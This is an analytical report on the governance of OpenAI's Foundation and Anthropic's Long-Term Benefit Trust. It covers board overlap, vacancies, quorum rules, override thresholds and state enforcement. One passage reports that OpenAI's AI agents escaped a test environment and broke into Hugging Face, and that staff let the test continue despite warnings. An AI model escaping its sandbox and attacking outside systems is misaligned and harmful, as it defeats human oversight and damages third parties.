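OpenAI relies on a nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, rather than a supermajority clause. The Foundation controls who sits on the board of the commercial company, OpenAI Group, which is a public benefit corporation. Shareholders don't elect the Foundation's directors. But nine of those eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to dismiss themselves or one another to use the Foundation's main power.

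### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its for-profit company run the business while its nonprofit funded work in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have sued to stop the change. After they intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the terms as concessions his office had secured (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection on 28 October, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*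 (2025) summarises its conditions.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N. While it holds these shares, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove directors at any time. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, merge or sell important assets. The Foundation owned 26% of the company's ordinary equity when the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest.

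The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security issues, the committee and the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission (ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity) and not shareholders' profits.

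### Who may sit where

The table lists the conditions in California's memorandum that affect who sits on each board, and what each one leaves open.

| Subject | Condition | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them and can remove them | How soon it must fill an empty seat |
| Independence | A majority of the company's directors must be independent, with no job in the company and no relationship that could compromise their judgment | The company's own board decides who qualifies |
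| Company committees | Only independent directors may sit on the audit, pay and nominating committees | Their size and quorum |
| Safety committee chair | Must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board, but may observe all its meetings | Who takes over if the chair leaves |
| Overlap | Within one year, at least one more director must serve only on the Foundation's board | How long this must last |
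| Directors on both boards | Must attend yearly training on their duties to each | When they must sit out a vote |
| Notice to the attorney general | 21 days before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California; advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's powers | Resignations, appointments and changes to the Foundation's bylaws |

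Delaware's conditions are similar, but its summary mentions advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover more than California's list.

The two states also worded the overlap condition differently. Delaware required the Foundation to have at least two directors, including the committee chair, who do not sit on the company's board. California required "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means in office in October 2025, someone already on both boards had to give up the company seat. OpenAI seems to have read it that way at first, because it promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there. It later appointed a new director instead. That meets Delaware's wording, and it meets California's if "current" means in office at the deadline.

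### What the documents leave out

Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary sets a quorum, a minimum size, or a deadline for replacing departing members, either for the two boards or for the safety committee. The overlap condition set a deadline for adding a second Foundation-only director, but nothing indicates how soon a replacement must be appointed if that director resigns.

The rules on removal cover only the company's directors. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, points out that the Foundation shares the power to remove them. Holders of two thirds of the company's shares can also remove directors, but no more than a third of the board, currently three of nine, in any twelve months.

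Shareholders would find this hard. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares must vote for the removal. New investment may since have cut the Foundation's stake to about 22%, which would lower that figure to about 86%. Even if they removed directors, shareholders could not fill the empty seats, because the Foundation chooses the replacements.

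The memorandum has no rule on who may remove the Foundation's own directors. If the 2016 bylaws' rules still apply, six of the eleven directors could remove both people who serve only on the Foundation's board, without cause or a meeting. The Foundation would then need a new chair from outside the company's board, but the remaining nine directors would choose that person.

### Membership through 2026

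Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* lists nine Foundation directors at the time the restructuring took effect. Six had served since March 2024 or earlier: Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Larry Summers. The other three were Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; Adebayo Ogunlesi, an investor; and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter chaired the safety committee and was the only one of the nine without a seat on the company's board.

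By June 2026, Summers had left and OpenAI listed eight directors. In July, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of BNY, would join both boards. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company.

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later a trustee of Anthropic's Trust. OpenAI's directors considered him for a seat during their deadlock in 2023. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

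| Date | Foundation directors | Company directors | On both boards | Foundation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| June 2026 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

The numbers were the same in November 2026, when critics of the company published *OpenAI Report Card*. It accepted that Christiano's appointment met the overlap condition about six weeks early, but called the appointment the bare minimum. Appointing a newcomer left nine people serving on both boards, one more than when OpenAI made the promise, whereas moving an existing director off the company's board would have left eight.

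### How many departures would stop the safety committee?

The committee's size is uncertain. OpenAI (2024) named Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman when it created the committee, and Nakasone joined a few weeks later. Kolter has since replaced Taylor as chair. Besides Kolter and Christiano, D'Angelo was a member in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. The committee has five members if Nakasone and Seligman remain and Taylor and Altman have left.

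Its quorum is uncertain too, because the Foundation may have chosen a stricter rule than Delaware's default of a majority of members in office. The table shows how many departures would leave the committee or the Foundation's board without a quorum if the seats stayed empty.

| Body | Quorum is a majority of members in office | Quorum is a majority of all seats |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of three | 3 | 2 |
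| Committee of five | 5 | 3 |
| Foundation board of eleven | 11 | 6 |

Under the default rule, the committee could therefore keep working until its last member left. The Foundation's board could also appoint more of its directors to the committee, so the committee is unlikely to remain unable to act unless the board can't act either.

Capture by the company is the greater danger. If the committee does have five members and Kolter and Christiano both resign, the remaining three would still be a quorum under either rule and could keep approving models. All three would also be directors of the company whose models they review. The committee would have no eligible chair, but the memorandum does not require it to stop work until it has one.

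Even without a resignation, Kolter and Christiano would be a minority on a committee of five and would need one of the three company directors to vote with them to halt a release. The Foundation's board could also appoint more company directors to the committee. The memorandum would not clearly require the board to notify California, because the appointments would change the committee's membership rather than its authority.

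If the committee did lose its quorum, the outcome would depend on whether it holds a veto or an approval power. The memorandum promises a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right", in line with earlier practice, so losing its quorum would hold up new models. But Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that OpenAI's own safety framework leaves the final decision on releases to Altman or someone acting in his place. If the committee can only intervene against that decision, a release could go ahead while the committee was without a quorum.

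Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its "final review". He also said nobody had resisted. This sounds more like an approval requirement, though he gave no details of the models or the reasons. In its September report, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

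### Would the directors dismiss themselves?

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, argued that the overlap undermines the Foundation's power over the company's directors. The Foundation can remove a director who has put profit ahead of the mission. But if the whole company board has done so, nine of the eleven people who must judge its conduct took part in it.

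If the Foundation needs a majority of its eleven directors to remove someone from the company's board, Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes, all from people who sit on that board. The overlap also makes it harder to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Under a rule OpenAI reportedly adopted in 2025, two thirds of the company's non-employee directors must agree. With eight such directors now, a dismissal takes six votes and any three can block it. The Foundation could overcome their opposition by replacing company directors, but only if enough of the people who sit on both boards agreed.

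OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because the outside directors of 2023 already depended on managers for information, and Foundation directors who never attended company meetings might know even less. But a director can get the information without joining the company's board. Kolter, for example, may as chair attend all of that board's meetings, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive.

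Business interests give critics a second reason to doubt the directors. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, all of them on the company's board:

- Altman has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer.
- Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
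- Vélez and Vince run banks that buy OpenAI's products.

By that count, only three of the company's nine directors have no such tie. The company can still meet the independence condition because Altman is the only director who works there and the board itself judges which relationships matter. That judgment would be more convincing if someone other than the directors made it. Still, a tie doesn't prove bias. A bank that uses OpenAI's software, for example, may care more about whether the software is reliable than about OpenAI's profits.

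Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law at Loyola Law School, thought the 2025 agreement offered stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals. She still worried about directors who serve on both boards, telling Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He overlooks the dismissal of 2023, which was a real but failed attempt to do so. Kolter's later testimony about the delays is also evidence against his claim. The delays don't answer Hedley's objection, however, because a director risks much less by delaying a model than by dismissing a colleague.

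Christiano's appointment probably helps most inside the committee, where he and Kolter can question the company's evidence without having approved its business plans. They hold two of the eleven seats on the Foundation's board, so they can put objections on record but can't remove anyone by themselves.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, thought the law partly made up for the overlap. The Foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission, and the attorneys general can sue directors who breach it. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. In principle, either attorney general could act if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

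California also has the memorandum, which can end only if both sides agree in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the major changes that require 21 days' notice. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company executives every quarter. The memorandum has no similar requirement for the safety committee, so Kolter and Christiano have no guaranteed chance to report a problem privately.

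Some conditions are much easier to enforce than others. A court could readily find that the Foundation had missed the deadline for a second director who sits on only one board, because anyone can count such directors. It would be far harder to prove that nine directors had failed in their duty by keeping themselves in office, because they could give business or safety reasons for almost any decision and much of the evidence would be confidential.

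The attack that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 tested the committee and the attorneys general. Hundreds of AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warnings. It also found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company.

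The Foundation could ask for that help, since the memorandum obliges the company to provide reasonable staff and resources without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, but most members of that board, too, are company directors. At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

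California opened an investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November it sued the Foundation and the company, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

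The lawsuit makes the threat of enforcement more credible, since California sued one of its most valuable companies about a year after making a deal with it. The lawsuit is weaker evidence that the state will police the boards. The complaint's first page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the supervision of charities. The state also acted after the attack, while an oversight board is supposed to prevent one.

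An attorney general is also poorly placed to fix empty seats. Nothing in the memorandum lets the state appoint a director or a committee chair if the Foundation doesn't. The state would have to negotiate or ask a court for an order while the remaining directors kept governing. Both attorneys general are elected, so their successors may have other priorities. California also benefits from OpenAI's presence, and the memorandum opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state.

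The largest gap is that the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up its Class N shares, and most of the Foundation's powers over the company last only while it holds them. If a simple majority is enough, six of the nine overlapping directors could end the Foundation's control even if Kolter and Christiano both objected. Giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control, so California would get 21 days' notice, but the state has no veto and would have to persuade a court to intervene. This may soon matter in practice, because OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the sale.

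## Anthropic's Trust: five seats, one-year terms and trustees who choose their successors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elects a majority of the company's directors, but no trustee sits on the company's board. At OpenAI, most of the people who can remove the company's directors are company directors themselves. Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. The Trust has five seats, but all five have been filled for only about three months since Anthropic named the first trustees in 2023.

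### A shareholder with no stake in the profits

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design in the meantime. Anthropic's board spent a year searching for the first five trustees, and the company announced them in September 2023.

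The Trust is legally a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit named people. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances its shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Those powers come from a special share, which pays no dividends but lets the Trust elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors.

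Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation weigh the public interest against profit. But only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them, so the directors have little incentive to protect the public. Anthropic therefore created the Trust, a shareholder that gains nothing from profit. The Trust would consider, for example, whether the company's leaders had good reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect it to interfere in ordinary business.

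The Trust is also entitled to advance notice of some actions that could change the company significantly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives two examples from the company's charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. This notice doesn't give the trustees a veto. If they object, they have to persuade the directors to stop the transfer or replace the directors in time, and a Trust without a quorum could not replace anyone.

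### Nine trustees in three years

| Trustee | Main occupation when appointed | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | In office | |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | September 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
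| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 | Job at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a charity | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | In office | |
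| Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | Job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | In office | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard University | October 2026 | In office | |

After Matheny and Christiano left, Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical LessWrong post, quoted the promise. Fontaine, the first new trustee, joined about eighteen months after Matheny left.

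Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment and the departures of Bahl and Robinson together on 21 January 2026. The next table assumes that all three changes took effect that day. If Bahl and Robinson had left earlier, the Trust would have had only two members until Cuéllar joined.

| Period | Trustees in office | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | 5 | 3 months |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4 | 4 months |
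| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 | 14 months |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 4 | 7 months |
| January to July 2026 | 3 | 6 months |
| July to August 2026 | 4 | 1 month |
| August to October 2026 | 3 | 2 months |
| From October 2026 | 4 | 1 month by late November |

The Trust therefore had only three trustees for about 22 of its first 38 months. It has not been full since December 2023, and one seat was still empty when Anthropic filed the final prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, dates the remaining vacancy to Cuéllar's departure in August, which is true only of Cuéllar's own seat.

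Three of the five departures came from new jobs or conflicts of interest. Such departures are predictable when a trust looks for distinguished people with no financial stake in the company, because governments and other companies want to hire them too. Matheny's departure also shows that a trustee without shares can still have a conflict, in his case with his main employer's work.

The Trust has continued to elect directors and trustees despite its empty seats, but the vacancies have concentrated its power in fewer people. If a majority of the trustees in office can decide, then during those 22 months two people could have chosen most of the directors of one of the world's most valuable companies.

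The trustees may have found recruitment hard. The company's search for the first five took a year, and candidates must be willing to accept a demanding role without any shares. The California court worried in 1860 about the temptation to leave seats empty. Anthropic's trustees faced the same temptation, but nothing suggests that they gave in to it.

### Trustees who elect trustees

Anthropic's board chose the founding trustees, and the trustees have chosen every new trustee since. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, according to the final prospectus, the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the company board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit.

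The committee's right to notice gives the company a chance to object to a candidate, but Zinner does not describe a veto. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires the members of such a committee to be independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls a majority of its board. This exemption lets a senior executive learn in advance who may join the body that supervises the company.

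This is still much better protection than Meta's Oversight Board has, because Meta appoints the trustees who stand between it and the board. Anthropic's executives would have to influence the trustees informally, for example by telling them a candidate would be difficult to work with. That may be enough if the trustees want good relations with the company and have several acceptable candidates.

As the only founding member left, Shah has had a vote in every trustee election. His presence keeps some knowledge of early decisions on the Trust, as Adam D'Angelo's was meant to do on OpenAI's board after 2023. Every other current trustee joined while Shah was chair. Without a term limit, a chair can shape a small self-perpetuating body for many years, even if each appointment is sensible.

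Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not specify a quorum for the trustees' decisions, a way to remove a trustee mid-term, or what happens if a trustee's term ends before the others have voted on renewal. Delaware's quorum rules for company boards do not answer these questions because they apply to directors, not trustees. The answers depend on the Trust's own agreement, which Anthropic kept private for three years.

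On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the agreement as Exhibit 99.1, one of 33 exhibits to the prospectus.

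The public description, "majority vote", could mean a majority of the trustees in office or of all five seats. The effect of further departures depends on which one the agreement uses. Suppose only three trustees remain and they disagree two to one. If a majority of those in office is enough, the two can elect two allies, giving their side four of the five seats. If the majority must be of all five seats, the three have to agree, so any one of them can keep both seats empty. After one more departure, the remaining two could not elect a new trustee under this second rule.

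The one-year terms also make it easier to remove a dissenter. If the trustees vote on each renewal, a majority can drop a colleague when that colleague's term ends, without proving misconduct. This is effectively removal without cause, delayed by up to a year. It protects the Trust against a member who stops doing the work, but it also lets a narrow majority become permanent. If the five trustees split three to two, the three could replace the other two with allies within a year.

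Annual terms create a risk of paralysis too. The five founding trustees began together, so their terms presumably ended together. If they deadlocked over renewals and the agreement had no holdover clause, all five seats could become vacant on the same day. Courts can usually appoint a trustee when a trust has none, but that takes time, and a judge might know little about AI.

### From trustee to executive

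Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who had co-led a state working group on advanced AI, served on the Trust for about seven months. In August 2026 he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and relations with governments. Anthropic said he had stepped down from the Trust to take the job and that the trustees would choose his successor under their "normal process".

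The Trust's main protection against conflicts of interest is that trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic (2026) repeated in July that trustees hold no equity and are independent of its managers and investors. This rule does not cover the financial interest of a trustee who hopes to work for the company later. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and a senior executive there presumably receives some pay in shares.

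The danger is mostly in what a trustee does before leaving. The Trust can replace most of the directors, and the directors supervise the executives who make job offers. A trustee who wants an offer therefore has a reason not to support a director those executives dislike. Colleagues may never notice, because staying silent in a meeting leaves no evidence.

There is no evidence that Cuéllar did this. Anthropic has not said when it first discussed the job with him, and he left the Trust rather than hold both positions. But he was a trustee when Bernanke joined in July, so he presumably had a vote on that appointment. Within weeks, he was working for the company that Bernanke helps to oversee. Even if everyone acted properly, outsiders can't tell whether the Trust chose Bernanke without regard to Cuéllar's future employer.

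A waiting period would reduce the problem. For example, Anthropic could promise not to hire or pay trustees for a year after they leave. The promise has to bind the company, since a company that wants to hire a former trustee has no reason to enforce a rule that binds only the trustee. It should be in a document that the directors cannot change by themselves.

The rule would make recruitment harder, and the Trust already struggles to fill its seats. Someone who accepts a one-year term would give up the chance to work at Anthropic for two years. That would probably deter few people like Bernanke, whose careers don't depend on AI companies. It would matter more to younger AI safety specialists, whose technical knowledge the Trust most needs, because a handful of companies offer many of the best jobs in their field.

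Seniority is not a reliable substitute for a rule, though. Cuéllar had already been a judge and the head of a leading research institute, so before August he would have seemed not to need a job at an AI company.

A waiting period might also keep seats filled. If Cuéllar had been unable to join Anthropic for a year, the company would probably have hired someone else, and he might have remained a trustee. The Trust would then have had five members when Stubbs arrived. This is only one departure, but it suggests that a waiting period could either increase vacancies by discouraging candidates from accepting a seat or reduce them by discouraging trustees from leaving for the company.

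A milder rule would require trustees to tell one another as soon as they discuss a job with Anthropic, and to stop voting from then on. This would barely affect recruitment, but it would not cover a trustee who is only hoping for an offer, and on a Trust of three it would leave two people to decide everything. A one-year wait seems worth the added difficulty in recruiting, because it rules out only one employer.

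Extending the ban to Anthropic's competitors would be harder to justify. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, about 29 months after leaving the Trust, so a two-year ban would already have ended. A longer or permanent ban would have kept an experienced overseer off another board that needed him, and would have done little to stop trustees from being biased towards Anthropic.

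### The shareholder override

If a group of trustees took control of the Trust, the other trustees might be unable to remove them, and the public has no vote. The Trust's designers therefore gave shareholders a way to change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by John Morley of Yale Law School and other lawyers who had worked on the design, described three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also do so, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. It has since gained that power, so this route should now be closed. A supermajority of shareholders could also act alone, which the lawyers called "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees".

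Their defence starts from the fact that nobody had tried such a structure. A founder who makes an untested body impossible to change also makes its mistakes permanent, as companies with frozen charters have learned. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and was not yet ready to recommend it to others. It wanted a way to correct errors that investors could not easily use to escape oversight. The required supermajority would therefore rise as the Trust's power grew, because by then the company would have more experience and more would be at stake.

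If every trustee resigned, or if two remaining trustees could not elect a third, shareholders could also use an override to write a new rule and get the Trust working again.

Anthropic did not publish the size of the supermajority in 2023, and critics focused on that omission. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the Trust exists to resist people with enormous financial incentives, which is hard even with a well-written agreement. An agreement could leave the trustees without practical power even if nobody intended that. If the threshold was low, a few large investors might be able to abolish the Trust whenever it caused them trouble.

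loops found no clause in the September 2026 charter that let shareholders override the Trust. The charter did allow the special share to become an ordinary one, but only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that the override had to be in the trust agreement and urged Anthropic to publish that agreement. loops also pointed to an unpublished voting agreement that might have limited how the Trust could choose directors.

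Reports in 2026 put the threshold at 85% of shareholders' voting power, which answers the fear that it was low. But Anthropic's listing in November changed who could reach it. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company's stock, but Zinner reports that their shares carry no vote on general matters. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote.

If the 85% refers to that general vote, the founders could defeat any override, even one that every other shareholder supported. With the founders in favour, an override would need another 34.9 percentage points from the 49.9 that ordinary shares carry, or about 70% of those shares' votes. If a fifth of the ordinary votes were not cast, it would need about 87% of the rest. The founders also own some ordinary shares, so outside shareholders would have to supply somewhat less than this.

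In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that let them vote on only a few matters. If overruling the Trust is one of those matters, employees could provide votes that would otherwise have to come from public shareholders.

On either reading, the override no longer works quite as its designers described. They presented it as protection for shareholders against the trustees, but public shareholders cannot use it unless the founders agree. The people best placed to use it now include the chief executive and the president, whose work the Trust is supposed to check. They still could not use it alone, and a public campaign to abolish the Trust would embarrass a company that advertises its commitment to safety. Even so, capture by management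 is now a more serious danger than a revolt by investors.

Critics also noticed who can sue the trustees. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so its founders have to give someone else that power. Morley and his colleagues wrote that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The company and its shareholders have a stronger motive to sue trustees for being too cautious than for being too lenient. At OpenAI, by contrast, two attorneys general can act on the public's behalf.

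Anthropic addressed much of the complaint about secrecy by filing the agreement, though it did so only when it wanted to sell shares to the public. The trustees' discussions remain private. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, closes with a commentary from the Trust. This gives the trustees a regular chance to criticise the company in public, but in a document the company produces.

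Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees in office in November 2026 had made it their main career. Their backgrounds are in global health, national security, economics and physics. Christiano, the only trustee whose main work was in AI safety research, left in April 2024. The Trust has had at least one empty seat ever since, so it could have recruited another specialist without asking anyone to leave.

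## Anthropic's company board: a lost majority and a plan for the founders' departure

Anthropic's board has seven authorised seats, and the Trust elects four of the directors. The Trust filled the last of its four seats in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's 14 April announcement of the appointment. This gave Trust-elected directors a majority, but they lost it less than seven weeks later when Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, resigned his Trust seat in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest.

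### Three against three

The best account of the vacancy comes from loops, who read the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and described the board as it stood on 7 October:

| Who elected the seat | Directors |
|---|---|
| The Trust (four seats) | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; Vas Narasimhan; one seat empty |
| Holders of common shares (two seats) | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president |
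| Holders of preferred shares (one seat) | Yasmin Razavi |

This is one forum author's reading of a legal document, and loops worked out by elimination that Liddell held a Trust seat.

With every seat full, the four Trust-elected directors could outvote the other three. After Kreps left, the same vote would have split three to three, and the charter let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. This would in effect have given a second vote to Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the board supervises. There is no public sign that the board ever split this way.

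More departures from Trust seats would have made things worse:

| Trust-elected directors | Other directors | Result if the two groups disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | The Trust-elected directors win |
| 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides |
| 2 | 3 | The other directors win |
| 1 | 3 | The other directors win |
| 0 | 3 | No quorum |

The last row assumes Delaware's default quorum, a majority of all seats, which is four on this board, so the other three directors cannot meet without at least one Trust-elected director. The Trust-elected directors could therefore have kept Amodei from using his tie-break by all staying away, but then the board could not have decided anything, and the executives would have carried on with the authority they already had.

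The tie-break mattered most when the chief executive's side wanted the board to act. For example, a simple majority of the board could issue authorised shares, so the Amodeis and Razavi could have approved a share issue that every Trust-elected director opposed. The tie-break mattered less when the three Trust-elected directors wanted the board to order the company to stop something, such as releasing a model, because a tied motion normally fails even if nobody has a casting vote. Losing the fourth vote weakened their oversight more than the tie-break did.

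The same is true of dismissing the chief executive. Four Trust-elected directors could do it. With three, the vote would have tied. Amodei's conflict of interest would presumably have prevented him from breaking the tie, but the motion would still have failed and he would have kept his job. The three could have won, by three votes to two, only if the conflict had stopped him from voting at all.

Even four seats did not always give the Trust control. For certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement, earlier versions of the charter required approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so four Trust-elected directors would have needed one more vote. loops did not find that rule in the September charter.

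### A seat nobody filled

As far as the September charter shows, the Trust could replace Kreps without a vote by anyone outside it. Under Delaware's default rules, when a director elected by one class of shares leaves, the remaining directors elected by that class can also fill the seat. Unless Anthropic's documents ruled this out, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan could have chosen Kreps's replacement. More than four months after the resignation, the seat was still empty, and loops remarked that the Trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat".

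OpenAI's directors deadlocked in 2023 when they quarrelled over candidates, but nobody has reported a quarrel at the Trust. The Trust may have been slow to appoint a director because it was short of members itself. It had only three of its five trustees for most of those months, and it had to find new trustees as well as a director.

It is not clear whether the Trust had filled the seat by the time Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. Bilanz reported on 22 October that the Trust determines four of the seven directors. The Trust does control four seats, but one could still have been empty. A Reuters report of 27 October, which KSL carried, mentioned Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but no fourth Trust-elected director.

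Anthropic may have removed the tie-break when it listed its shares. It had to change its charter again to create new classes of shares for its founders and employees, as loops had predicted. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company set its share price, summarises the new structure on its cover without mentioning a tie-break. A summary could easily omit such a detail, so Amodei may still have his casting vote.

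The summary says that Trust-elected directors will be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. That count includes empty seats, so Anthropic could have kept this promise throughout the summer of 2026 while the Trust-elected directors had no majority. A stronger charter would give those directors enough votes to keep a majority even when one of their seats is empty. Delaware law lets a charter give some directors more votes than others.

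Vacancies also matter on the board's committees. In October, Narasimhan and Liddell were the only members of the safety and risk committee. Two members can deadlock over any decision. If one leaves and Anthropic hasn't set a stricter quorum than Delaware's default, the other can act as the whole committee. A single director could then be responsible for the board's closest review of the dangers of new models.

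### Who votes after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) sold or helped existing holders to sell 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. The buyers received Class A shares, one of five classes that Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
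|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no vote on general matters |
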